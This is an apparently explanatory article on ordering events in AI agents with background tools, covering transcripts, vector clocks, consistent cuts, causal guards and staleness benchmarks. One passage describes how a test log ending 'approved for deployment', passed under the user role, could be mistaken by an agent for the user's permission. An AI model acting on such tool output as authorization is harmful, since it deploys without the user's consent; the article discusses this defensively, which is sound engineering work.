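# Keeping the order of events correct in AI agents with asynchronous tools

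## What an agent's transcript records, and what background tools change

An AI agent is a large language model joined to ordinary software that lets it take actions such as editing files, searching the web, sending messages and running programs. The model itself only takes in text or images and produces text. All its information about the current task, including what the user has allowed, comes from a written record that the software assembles and sends to it. This record is a single ordered list of entries.

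When agents did one thing at a time, the order of entries in the transcript matched the order of events closely enough to rely on. Many agents now start slow jobs in the background and carry on with other work, so the user, the model and several programs are all active at once. The transcript can then show events in the wrong order. An agent that relies on it may treat an action as approved when nobody approved it, or when the user has since withdrawn approval. Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate without a shared clock, have long dealt with similar problems, and much of their theory applies here.

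### The harness and the transcript

The software around the model is usually called the harness, or scaffold. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes it as the system that "processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls, and returns results". The guide calls the record of a run the transcript, which holds the model's outputs, its reasoning, its tool calls and everything those calls returned.

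*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the model's input in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a "list of items". Each message in the list has a type, a role and some content. The role indicates how much weight the model should give the content. The roles, in descending order of weight, are system, developer, user and assistant, where assistant marks the model's own earlier output. None of the three fields contains a timestamp.

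A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, such as running a command or querying a database. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name, the arguments and a call ID. The harness carries out the request and adds a tool result to the transcript under the same ID. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The call ID matches the result to its call but doesn't record when the operation ended.

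### One thing at a time

In a synchronous agent, the harness sends the model the user's message and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls and stops. The harness runs the tools, then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the results. This cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. The model does not run while the tools are running, so it cannot produce anything between a call and its result.

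Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, and the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, so OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation. Changing an entry in the middle would lose that saving, so Codex adds new entries at the end wherever it can. Bolin notes that if the user changes the agent's permissions mid-conversation, the harness appends a new description of them and leaves the old one in place. When the list of entries grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that represents what has happened so far. Between these replacements, an entry's position shows when the harness recorded it, not necessarily when the event happened.

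With synchronous tools, the order of the transcript seldom differs much from the order of events. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents*, described the agents of their day as strictly turn-based, so a user with a second request had to wait for the first to finish or abort it. But even in this simple loop, the transcript can misplace what a user types during a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude's API returns an error if any text comes before the tool results in the message that returns them. If the harness puts the user's text and the tool's result in one message, text typed a minute before the tool finished will appear after the result.

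### Several things at once

An asynchronous tool lets the model continue without waiting for the result. The harness starts the job and returns a receipt, typically a job number. The outcome arrives later, often as a background notification, which is a message from the harness that a job has finished, failed or changed state.

Background tools are now a standard feature of agent products. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a background command immediately returns a task ID, and the agent can answer new prompts while the command runs. *Interactive mode*, a page of the product's manual, lists test runners among the commands commonly run this way. A command that reaches its time limit usually moves to the background automatically, so an agent can become asynchronous without anyone asking for it. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* can send a job's output into the running agent when the job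 ends. According to Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*, function calls in Google's interface for voice agents do not block the model by default. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a similar option for GPT-6 Astra and later models.

The model's input has changed much less. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026) points out that the software may run many things concurrently, but the model still reads an ordered sequence in which a finished result is a later event. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) tried a different arrangement in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, giving parallel processes of one model separate blocks of memory that each process could read while another was still writing to them. The combined memory does not correspond to any single sequence of text, but without extra training, Qwen models could use it for tasks such as watching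 video and monitoring a computer system. The same paper notes, however, that developers built language models for sequences and trained them on turns. The products described above still work that way.

So the harness has to record simultaneous activity in one list, and different harnesses use different rules to do this. In LiveKit's *Async tools*, the documentation for a voice agent toolkit, the first update from a background tool reaches the model before normal conversation resumes, and later ones arrive only when the agent is idle. The harness in Nous Research's *Background completion backlogs* merges finished jobs into one notification if they are ready together. Ginart and colleagues used a priority queue in which lower numbers go first. A user's message had priority −1 and a tool's result 1 by default, so a waiting message would enter the list before a waiting result. A developer could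 reverse that order by giving an important tool a priority of −2, so the same events at the same times would produce a different transcript.

Ginart and colleagues reported in 2024 that the leading models could still get confused by out-of-order messages, even with prompts written to handle them. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models two or three unrelated tasks at a time and delayed the tools' results, so that a model had to wait or switch to another task. The models did clearly worse than when results came back immediately, and a typical error was continuing a task before getting a result it depended on. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The models lost track of what they did not yet know, which an agent with a pending approval also has to keep track of, although the benchmark does not test permission itself.

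### An example: "Deploy now?"

A programmer asks a coding agent to test a new version of a program in the background, and to ask before deploying it (putting it into service). The agent starts the tests and asks, "Deploy now?" The programmer types "yes". Meanwhile, the tests finish with three failures. When the harness builds the model's next input, it has both the programmer's answer and the test report to add, and it puts the report first.

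| Step | What happened | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts the tests | The agent starts the tests |
| 2 | The agent asks whether to deploy | The agent asks whether to deploy |
| 3 | The user approves | The tests end with three failures |
| 4 | The tests end with three failures | The user approves |

The user answered with no test results on the screen, but the right-hand column, read from top to bottom, shows a user who learned of three failures and decided to deploy anyway. People do sometimes make that decision, for instance when they know the failing tests are out of date, so the agent has no obvious reason for doubt and deploys.

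Every entry in this transcript is accurate, but the last two are in the wrong order. Sorting them by when they happened would not always help. Suppose the tests had finished two seconds before the user pressed Enter, but the report had not yet appeared on the screen. The transcript would then match the true order of events, but the agent's conclusion would still be wrong because the user had not seen the failures.

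Later in the story, the agent has called the tool that deploys the new version, and the user types "wait, stop" while the call is still running. In Claude Code, a message typed during a tool call normally waits until the call finishes, although the user can press Escape to interrupt. With that rule, the model would read the deploy call, then a report of success, then "wait, stop", as if the user had objected after the deployment finished. If a harness instead put the message before the result, the agent might assume the objection came in time and tell the user it had stopped a deployment that in fact went through. Neither transcript shows whether the new version was already in service when the user objected.

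The "yes" is a grant, an event in which someone with authority permits an action. "Wait, stop" is a revocation, an event that withdraws a grant. A misplaced entry can mislead an agent about either one. It helps to separate three questions that tend to get mixed up in a single list.

The misplaced test report makes the order of events in the transcript wrong. The agent needs the correct order to know whether the user could have taken the failures into account when answering.

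An entry's role doesn't always show who wrote it, because the user role covers more than the user's words. Claude's interface puts tool results in user-role messages, and Codex puts a description of the working directory under the user role. If a test log ended with the words "approved for deployment", and the harness passed it on as plain text in the user role just after the agent asked for permission, the agent could mistake the program's output for the user's permission. Ginart and colleagues added a separate notification role, with a field for the source, to distinguish such entries from the user's own.

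A permission can be genuine, correctly labelled and in the right place, yet no longer hold when the agent acts on it, because the user has since said "stop". It may also never have covered the case at hand. The user in the example said yes, but whether that covers a version with three known failures depends on what the user meant.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Exact times on every entry would show that the "yes" came before the failures, but not whether a person or a program produced it. A reliable author label would not show whether the "yes" was later revoked.

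### Believed and actual authorization

When Anthropic tests agents, it distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Permission needs the same distinction. The agent's belief about its authorization is whatever the model treats as permitted given its transcript, while its actual authorization depends on what people with the relevant authority have granted and not withdrawn when the action takes effect.

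Codex describes its restrictions to the model and enforces them separately. The model reads a message describing its sandbox (the restricted environment in which its commands run) and when it must ask the user for approval. The sandbox enforces its limits regardless of what the model concludes from that message. However, the sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, so tools from other suppliers must provide their own safeguards. If the user tightens the rules while the model is replying, the model works from the old message until the next request, which includes the new one.

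An agent that wrongly believes it has permission can do much more harm than one that wrongly believes it lacks permission. In the example, the first mistake puts a faulty program in front of customers, while the second makes the user spend a few seconds answering a repeated question. The agent therefore has good reason to ask a second time when a grant of permission and a piece of bad news arrive close together.

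A more capable model may notice the ambiguity and do so, but it cannot resolve the ambiguity from the list, because the entries are the same whether or not the user saw the failures. In the "wait, stop" example, the model may have nothing to notice, because the message can still be in the harness's queue, where the model cannot read it, when the model decides on its next step.

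## Working out which event could have influenced which

The programmer's "yes" may not cover a version with three failed tests, depending partly on whether the failures could have influenced the answer. Even exact clock times do not settle this, because the test report may not have reached the screen before the programmer answered. Clocks on different computers can also disagree. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes a design for systems of many agents, notes that a log may then list a policy decision after the action that depended on it. Distributed computing has a definition of order that does not use clock times.

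### Happens-before

The definition dates from 1978, when Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, described a system as a set of processes that exchange messages. Each process goes through its own events one at a time, and sending or receiving a message counts as an event. Event a happens before event b, written a → b, in three cases:

- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first.
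- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- Some event c lies between them, so that a → c and c → b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. Even events an hour apart are concurrent if no chain of messages leads from one to the other.

In Lamport's reading, a → b means that a could have affected b, not that it did. For example, if a test report was on the user's screen, it happened before the user's next message, even if the user never looked at it. Concurrency is more informative because it rules out influence in both directions, provided that the record of messages is complete.

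The happens-before relation does not order concurrent events. A harness that records events in a transcript still has to list one before the other, and for any two concurrent events, either order is consistent with happens-before.

### Lamport clocks and vector clocks

A harness can work out these relations by counting events. The simplest method is the Lamport clock, which gives each process a single counter. Mattern's *Logical Time* sets out the rules. A process adds 1 to its counter at each event and attaches the current value to every message it sends. When it receives a message carrying the value t, it sets its counter to the larger of t and its own value, then adds 1. The counter's new value is the event's timestamp, C.

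These rules guarantee that if a → b, then C(a) < C(b). The reverse does not hold, because C(a) can also be less than C(b) when a and b are concurrent.

A vector clock keeps more information. Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern published the idea in the late 1980s, apparently independently, according to the blog post *Who invented vector clocks?*. Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process in the system. At each event it adds 1 to its own counter, and it attaches the whole list to every message. A process that receives a message compares the attached list with its own and keeps the larger number for each entry. Its list then shows how many events of each process could have influenced it so far.

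Event a happened before event b exactly when no entry in a's list is larger than the matching entry in b's, and at least one is smaller. If each list has an entry larger than the matching entry in the other, the events are concurrent.

The table applies both methods to the deployment example, with the user, the agent and the test job as the three participants. To keep it short, the table treats reading a message and responding to it as one event, except where the agent receives the report and the "yes".

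| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock (user, agent, job) |
|---|---|---|
| User sends the request | 1 | (1,0,0) |
| Agent starts the job | 2 | (1,1,0) |
| Agent asks "Deploy now?" | 3 | (1,2,0) |
| User answers "yes" | 4 | (2,2,0) |
| Job starts running | 3 | (1,1,1) |
| Tests fail | 4 | (1,1,2) |
| Agent receives the test report | 5 | (1,3,2) |
| Agent receives the "yes" | 6 | (2,4,2) |
| Agent calls the deploy tool | 7 | (2,5,2) |
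| User types "stop" | 5 | (3,2,0) |

The "yes" has the vector (2,2,0) and the failures have (1,1,2). The "yes" is ahead in the user's entry and the failures are ahead in the job's entry, so the two are concurrent. A quicker check uses only the job's entry. The failures were the job's second event, but the "yes" has 0 in that entry, so nothing from the job had reached the user.

The "stop" at (3,2,0) and the deploy call at (2,5,2) are concurrent too. The agent had not read the "stop" when it made the call, and the user had not seen the deployment announced on the screen when they sent it. The vectors do not show whether the new version went into service, because the server that runs it is not one of the three participants.

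The Lamport numbers are less help because an event with a smaller number didn't necessarily happen before one with a larger number. The test failures (4) and the "stop" (5) both have smaller numbers than the deploy call (7), but only the test failures happened before it. Someone looking only at the numbers could wrongly conclude that the objection also came first and the agent ignored it.

The "yes" and the failures both have the number 4 by chance. If the job had recorded one progress event before failing, the failures would have had the number 5. Two events with equal numbers must be concurrent, because if one had influenced the other, its number would be smaller. However, no numbering can give concurrent events equal numbers in every case. The "yes" is concurrent with both the start of the job and the failures, so all three would need the same number, but the start needs a smaller number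 than the failures because the job started before it failed.

Vector clocks take more space because the list grows with the number of participants. Mattern cites a proof by Charron-Bost that, in general, no shorter vector can capture the full relation. A sender can often save space, however, by transmitting only the entries that have changed. Simpler systems may not need vectors. According to *Token Coherence* (2026), on agents that share documents, version numbers are enough to keep a single document safe, but dependencies across several documents may require full vector clocks.

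### What the harness has to record

The vectors are accurate only if the harness correctly records which events reached the model, the user and each background job. This is easy for a background job, since the harness has the call that started it, including the arguments. For the model, the harness can save the list of entries in each call's input. The user is harder, because the harness needs a record of what was on the screen when the user typed, and Codex's message format has no field for that.

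If the screen had shown the failures before the user answered, the "yes" would have had the vector (2,2,2), and the failures, at (1,1,2), would have happened before it. If the screen had shown "Deploying" before the user typed "stop", the "stop" would have had the vector (3,5,2) and would have come after the deploy call. In both cases, the user would have typed the same word at the same time, and only the display would have been different.

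With one user and one harness, a single number can be enough to work out most of what could have influenced a user's message. The interface could tag each message with the position of the last transcript entry on display, and the harness could then determine that the "yes" was a reply to a screen without a test report. A report may appear while the user is typing, so for approvals it's safer to record this position at the first keystroke than at Enter. Even then, the user may not have read everything on display.

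Lamport also described a problem that no internal record can fix. Someone sends a request from one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who sends a second request from a different computer. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the phone call. Similarly, the programmer may have heard about the failures from a colleague or seen them in another window. The harness would then classify the "yes" as concurrent with the failures, although the programmer knew about them, and this would lead to one unnecessary question.

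In one of Lamport's remedies, people supply the missing information. The first caller tells the friend the request's timestamp, and the friend asks for a later timestamp on the second request. An approval button could similarly send the identifier of the test report displayed next to it. The other remedy uses well-synchronized physical clocks, but even perfect clocks would not show what the user had read.

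### Every model call reads a fixed snapshot

What could have influenced the agent also depends on when it counts as having received a message. A message may wait in the harness's queue for a minute before the model can read it. If the harness counted the message as received on arrival, a "stop" message in the queue would appear to have influenced a deploy call that the model was already writing. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate work to other agents, avoids this error by counting a result as seen only when it is part of the input of a call to the main agent.

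In ordinary agents, nothing can enter a call's input once the model has started generating. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes the usual evaluation of models as assuming a "frozen" world, in which nothing changes while the model computes. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's step into reading, generating and writing, and gives an example in which the world changes during generation. A booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it spends several seconds drafting a reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent then books the 14th, even though no part of the software has malfunctioned.

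Khan calls this error stale generation. In tests with real models, it appeared in 1%, 35% and 100% of cases on three kinds of task. Khan designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce those results, so the figures show how much the rate depends on the task but are weak evidence of how common the error is in practice.

A message that arrives while the model is generating output could not have influenced that output. Usually the output could not have influenced the message either, so the two are concurrent, even though the transcript lists the message second. This order can make an unrelated reply look like approval. Suppose the user types "ok" in reply to a progress update while the model is writing "Shall I delete the old logs too?" In the transcript, "ok" comes right after the question, but the vectors show that the user had not seen the question.

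If the interface streams text as the model writes it, the user may reply to the first half of a message while the model is still writing the second. The first half then happened before the reply, but the second half is concurrent with it. To capture this, the harness has to record how much of the output was on the screen when the user replied.

Yakushev and colleagues' shared-memory system is an exception to the fixed snapshot, because new information can influence the later part of an output. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in such a system would have to count as a separate event.

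### Consistent cuts

The input to a model call combines information about several participants, and its parts may date from different moments. In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport asked when such a combination is meaningful. They compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, too wide for one picture, by piecing together shots taken at slightly different times.

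The main example in Chandy and Lamport's "Distributed Snapshots" is a system in which two processes pass a single token back and forth. An observer records the state of the first process while it holds the token, then records the state of the connection after the process has sent the token but before it arrives. The combined record shows two tokens, although the system only ever has one.

A meaningful picture is now called a consistent cut. It is a set of events in which every event is accompanied by everything that happened before it. A cut that includes the receipt of a message must therefore include its sending, though it may include the sending without the receipt.

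Chandy and Lamport gave a method for taking such a picture without stopping the system. A process records its own state and then sends a marker along each outgoing connection before any other message. A process that receives a marker records its state if it hasn't already done so. Messages that arrive on a connection after the receiving process has recorded its state, but before that connection's marker, count as in transit. The method assumes that every connection delivers messages in the order they were sent.

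A harness can easily produce an inconsistent cut. Suppose the programmer does see the three failures on the screen and answers, "Fine, ignore those three." The harness forwards the answer immediately but holds back the test report to combine it with other notifications. The model then reads a reply to a report that is missing from its input. The harness can detect the gap because the reply's vector has a 2 in the job's entry, while the input contains no events from the job. It can then insert the report before the reply. Mattern describes this use of timestamps, in which an observer postpones messages that arrive too early. Delaying a "stop" in this way would be unwise, since the delay could do more harm than a missing explanation.

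A consistent cut can also be out of date. The input that led to the deploy call contained the report and the "yes" but not the "stop". It was still consistent, because nothing in it depended on the "stop". Chandy and Lamport wanted snapshots mainly for detecting stable properties, which remain true once they become true. An agent can therefore rely on an old but consistent snapshot to tell that a test run has finished, but not that the user still permits deployment, because the user can withdraw permission at any time.

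### Causal Past Logic

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses vector clocks to control what a group of agents does next. Causal Past Logic is a language for writing guards, which are conditions at the points where a workflow branches or repeats. Each guard belongs to one participant, which evaluates it using only its causal past, meaning all the events that could have influenced that participant so far.

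A guard can use variables in the participant's own memory and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". It can also contain these expressions:

- @A.x is the value of the variable x at the latest event of participant A in the causal past.
- @A(φ) is true if the condition φ held at that event.
- Y φ is true if φ held at the same participant's previous event.
- φ S ψ, read "φ since ψ", is true if ψ held at some event of that participant, up to and including the current one, and φ has held at all its events after that.

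Bollig's main example is a group of agents that reviews changes to a program. One runs tests, one looks for security problems, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge the change. Part of its guard is @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed). This means that the tests passed and, as far as the Committer can know, have not failed or restarted since. The guard applies a similar condition to the security check and requires both results to be for the version now up for merging.

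If the causal past contains no event of A, then @A(φ) is false. A Committer with no test runner event in its causal past therefore cannot satisfy a guard that requires a pass. But it would satisfy a guard written as "not @TestRunner(status = failed)", which would let the change through.

Guards can also be nested, which suits the deployment example. Bollig's example has no human participant, but if the user were a participant, the agent's guard could be @User(message = yes ∧ @Job(status = passed)). This requires the user's latest known message to be "yes" and the latest job event that could have reached the user by then to be a pass. In the deployment example, no job event had reached the user, so the guard is false and the agent does not deploy.

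To evaluate guards, each participant keeps a vector clock and a table. The table has a row for every participant, with the truth values of the conditions and the values of the relevant variables at that participant's latest known event. When a participant sends a message, it adds 1 to its own counter, re-evaluates the conditions and attaches the clock and the table. When it receives a message, it compares the counters and copies only the rows that are newer in the message, so an old message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information. It then takes the larger value of each counter, adds 1 to its own and re-evaluates the conditions.

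Bollig proved that the truth value a participant computes this way always equals the one the logic's definitions assign to the guard at that event. The Lean proof checker verified the theorem, but the check did not cover the limits on memory use or the step from the mathematical description to finite tables.

The theorem concerns what a participant could have known, which may differ from the current state of the world. In one of Bollig's cases, the tests pass and a later check finds a failure, but the report of that failure hasn't reached the Committer when it decides. The guard is therefore true, and the Committer merges the change. A monitor with a single log sorted by sending time would have blocked the merge. Similarly, a guard that checks permission will correctly exclude a "yes" that came before the bad news, but it cannot account for a "stop" that hasn't arrived.

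The overhead was small for a small group. With four participants and the full guard for merging, each event took at most 0.07 milliseconds to process, and each message carried 1.2 kilobytes of extra data. In a separate test, increasing the group from 2 to 32 participants raised the extra data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes. With the largest guard, which had 128 conditions on 128 variables, sending or receiving a message took about 3 milliseconds and required 58 kilobytes per message.

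Bollig also had Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, write workflows with guards from short descriptions. It did two tasks three times each, and all six final versions behaved correctly. In one run, Codex first applied "since" to the wrong participant's history, then found the error with its own tests and corrected it. The trials did not cover telling one version's test results from another's, which the merging example depends on.

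### Use by the harness and use by the model

Causal information may be of little use if the model ignores it, and models do handle late results badly. Zeng and colleagues gave nine agents 200 tasks in which a result from a helper agent arrived while the main agent was working. In one task, a helper reports that the tests pass, and another helper's cleanup then changes the code. The test report no longer applies, but the main agent receives no notice of this. The nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100 for how well they responded to the late result. Instructing three of them to rebuild the plan after every result raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

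The benchmark deliberately gave the main agent no information about which earlier work a result affected, so the scores reflect what the models could work out themselves. The scores don't show whether a model would do better with a plain note such as "The user sent this before the test report appeared." Such a note is probably easier for a model to use than (2,2,0), but the model could still overlook it.

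The harness can use the information without relying on the model. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that logs which version of each shared document an agent has fetched. If an agent fetches version 3 of a database description and another agent then replaces it with version 4, the server refuses any work the first agent submits based on version 3. The first agent gets an error, reads the new version and tries again, without needing to understand version numbers. In one experiment, none of 638 accepted submissions were based on an outdated version with the check on, compared with 590 of 639 with the check off.

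The same study suggests that asking the model what it relied on is unreliable. When agents listed the documents they had used, a human reviewer judged 49% of the claims false, and a language model judged 32% false. The server's log is also incomplete, because it records only what agents fetch through the server. Within a single step, it captured about a quarter of the documents that agents referred to. It captured far more over a whole session, but agents may not use every document they fetch.

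Such checks can add little to token use. In Khan's separate study of stale generation, locking shared data while an agent worked multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with one model and up to 2.3 with another. Letting agents proceed and checking for changes before accepting their work added about 8% on one workload and no measurable amount on the others.

In the deployment example, the harness could compare the vector of the "yes" with that of the latest test report before passing on the deploy call. If the comparison shows that the report couldn't have influenced the "yes", the harness can hold the call and ask the user again. It can also check its own queue for a "stop".

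The harness cannot easily determine which new events affect which approvals. If every new event cancelled every earlier approval, the user would have to answer too many questions. Developers can write fixed rules for a few serious cases, such as failed tests before a deployment, and leave the rest to the model. A note about what the user had seen before approving may still help the model decide. Neither the rules nor the model can act on a "stop" that has not yet reached the harness, so the system that carries out the deployment needs its own check.

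## Timestamps and the age of what the agent knows

A vector clock can show that the failed tests did not influence the programmer's "yes", but it doesn't record how much time passed. The vectors in the deployment example would be the same whether the programmer answered after five seconds or five days. After five days, the agent would have good reason to ask again, because the code and the programmer's intentions may have changed. Wall-clock timestamps, meaning ordinary dates and times, let the agent calculate the delay.

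Timestamps also make expiry possible. An approval "for the next hour" ends without anyone sending a message, so a vector clock has no event to count. The harness has to compare the current time with the time of the approval.

However, even accurate timestamps do not replace causal order. They show that a later event did not influence an earlier one, but not whether the earlier event influenced the later one.

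### Four times for one result

A harness could record at least four times for the result of a background job:

- when the job read the world (for a test run, when it copied the code)
- when the job finished
- when the harness received the result
- when the model first saw the result, which is the start of the first model call that had it in the input

Suppose that in the deployment example the tests pass, but a colleague changes the code while they are running.

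| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The test job copies the code |
| 14:06 | A colleague changes the code |
| 14:10 | The tests finish, and all of them pass |
| 14:11 | The harness receives the report |
| 14:15 | The model first sees the report |

If the harness stamps the report only with 14:15, the report looks nine minutes newer than the colleague's change. The agent could reasonably conclude that the tests covered the change and deploy untested code. The times of receipt and completion are also misleading because both fall after the change at 14:06, so the agent needs the 14:00 timestamp to see that the tests did not cover it.

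In the original version of the example, with three failures, the harness put the test report and the "yes" into the same input. The model first received both at the same moment, so this kind of timestamp would be identical for both and would not show which came first.

Communications engineers measure this with the Age of Information. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines it as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where t is the current time and u(t) is the time at which the source generated the newest update received so far. If copying the code counts as generating the update, the report is already 15 minutes old when the model first sees it. *Information Latency* (2026) describes a refinement, the Age of Incorrect Information, which measures how long a belief has been wrong. In the example, this is nine minutes, counted from the colleague's change. The harness can calculate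 the Age of Information from the report's timestamps, but to calculate the Age of Incorrect Information it has to find out that the code changed.

Logging software already records some of these times separately. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, a standard for program logs, has one field for when an event occurred, by the clock at its source, and another for when the collecting system observed it. The first field is optional because the source's time may be unknown. According to Google Cloud's *OTLP log record to log entry mapping*, the company's logging service sets its main timestamp to the event time if there is one, otherwise to the observation time, and if both are missing, to the time it received the entry. An agent that reads only this field cannot tell which of the three times it has, so a harness would do better to leave an unknown time blank.

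The job's clock may also differ from the harness's clock. A job can avoid this problem by reporting a duration, for example that it copied the code ten minutes before it finished. The harness subtracts those ten minutes from the time it received the report, by its own clock, and gets 14:01, which is wrong only by the minute the report spent in transit.

Sometimes the harness cannot determine when a tool's information was collected, because the tool answered from a stored copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search services, changed web pages between questions. In one test, OpenAI's service gave an outdated answer to about 60% of follow-up questions, even though it had fetched the new version of the page while handling the same question. The service probably answered from its stored copy and used the fetch only to refresh that copy for next time. A tool that keeps copies therefore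 has to report when it last refreshed the one it used. *ChurnBench* (2026) recommends recording this time separately for each item, after finding that the age of the store as a whole did not determine how stale the answers were.

### Whether models take timestamps into account

A model can receive timestamps in its prompt but has no access to the time it has spent generating (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026). If an input gives the time as 14:15 and the model then writes for four minutes, it is still working with 14:15 when it finishes.

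Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models consider elapsed time when deciding whether to look something up again. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from airline baggage rules to stock market orders. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again. Every conversation has three versions, identical except for the gap before the last question. The gaps averaged about three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing subjects, and three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing ones.

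At least five people, drawn from students and paid crowd workers, judged each version, choosing or leaning towards either a direct answer or a new tool call. The researchers threw out submissions from people who repeatedly wanted a new check after a short gap but not after a long one. They then kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which people had a clear preference, so the models' low scores do not come from questions that divided the judges.

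The study tested 18 models, from OpenAI and the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families, with and without a timestamp at the start of every message. The score is the average of two rates: how often a model called a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. Guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation looked identical, so even the best model scored just above 55%. With timestamps, no model scored more than 65%.

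Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, even when people wanted a direct answer. Cheng and colleagues found that the models also called tools more in longer conversations with similar time gaps, so they may have been using the number of turns as a rough measure of how old their information was. Arithmetic was probably not the obstacle, because stating the elapsed time outright ("2 minutes passed") added at most four percentage points. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but few of the other models. Training five small open models on the human preferences produced large gains.

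These models are now old, and newer ones are good at reading time when asked about it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long their own finished runs had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other time cues in the transcripts, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Current models can therefore interpret the time, but they depend on the harness to supply it. The experiment does not show whether they would consider the age of a test report without being asked about time, which the TicToc models failed to do.

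A smaller test suggests that age is a weak signal even when the model can see it. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a genuine tool result from a different task, so acting on it was always a mistake. Fields showing the result's age and version made no difference when the result was recent or moderately old, and the model made the mistake every time. When the result was very old, the fields cut the error rate from 100% to 60%. An explicit notice that the earlier authorization had been revoked cut it to 20%. The test covered one model, with about ten trials per setting, so the figures are rough, but they fit the idea that models respond better to being told about a change than to a number from which they could infer it.

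### Elapsed time outside the prompt

A timestamp in a prompt is only text, so other text, such as a false time in a web page or log, can contradict or imitate it. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) supplied the elapsed time through a separate channel that text cannot alter.

The method turns the number of elapsed seconds into 31 numbers: a sine and a cosine at each of 15 scales, from two seconds to a week, plus a logarithm. Small added modules use these numbers to adjust the values the model computes internally. A value h becomes h + α(γh + β), where γ and β depend on the elapsed time and α is learned and controls the strength of the adjustment. The weights of the original model, Qwen2.5-3B, stayed fixed, and the trained additions made up about 0.3% of all parameters.

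The model had to choose one of four actions, such as reusing a stored result or refreshing it, given how long the result remained valid. It chose correctly 93% of the time with the hidden channel and 55% of the time when the channel carried no time information. A version trained on ordinary written timestamps reached 99%. The original model, without this training, scored 37% whether or not the prompt contained a timestamp, which agrees with the TicToc finding that models have to learn to use timestamps.

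The hidden channel also depends on an accurate clock. When the researchers supplied the wrong elapsed time, accuracy fell to 33%, and in about nine out of ten cases where the wrong time pointed to a different available action, the model chose that action. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks. If a user approves deployments for one hour, the harness can compare two times and refuse any call made after the hour is up, without relying on the model's judgment.

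### Finding out that a source has changed

An agent needs to know whether a result still holds, and the result's age is only a proxy for that. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines staleness without using time. An observation o, made by reading a resource R, is stale at step j if it is still in the model's context and o ≠ readⱼ(R), where readⱼ(R) is what reading R would return at that step. A context is incoherent if it contains at least one stale observation. A result can therefore go stale within a second or stay current for years.

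In one example, an agent reads that a shop ships orders of 100 or more for free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 in the configuration file. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify for free shipping.

To measure the problem, the researchers built 40 tasks from questions that require facts from several documents. They altered a fact in the files, waited until the agent had read it, and restored the original. The agent could answer correctly only if it stopped relying on what it had read. Their remedy, Concord, records which file and lines each observation came from. When a file changes, Concord finds the affected observations and corrects small differences in the context. If the difference is large, it removes the old text and prompts the agent to reread the file.

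| What the harness did after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Added a notice that the file had changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Required the agent to view the old and new text | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Used Concord | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Concord also used 46% fewer tokens than requiring the agent to view both the old and new text. The notices helped mainly when they led the agent to reread a file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file after a notice, but in only 6 of the other 22.

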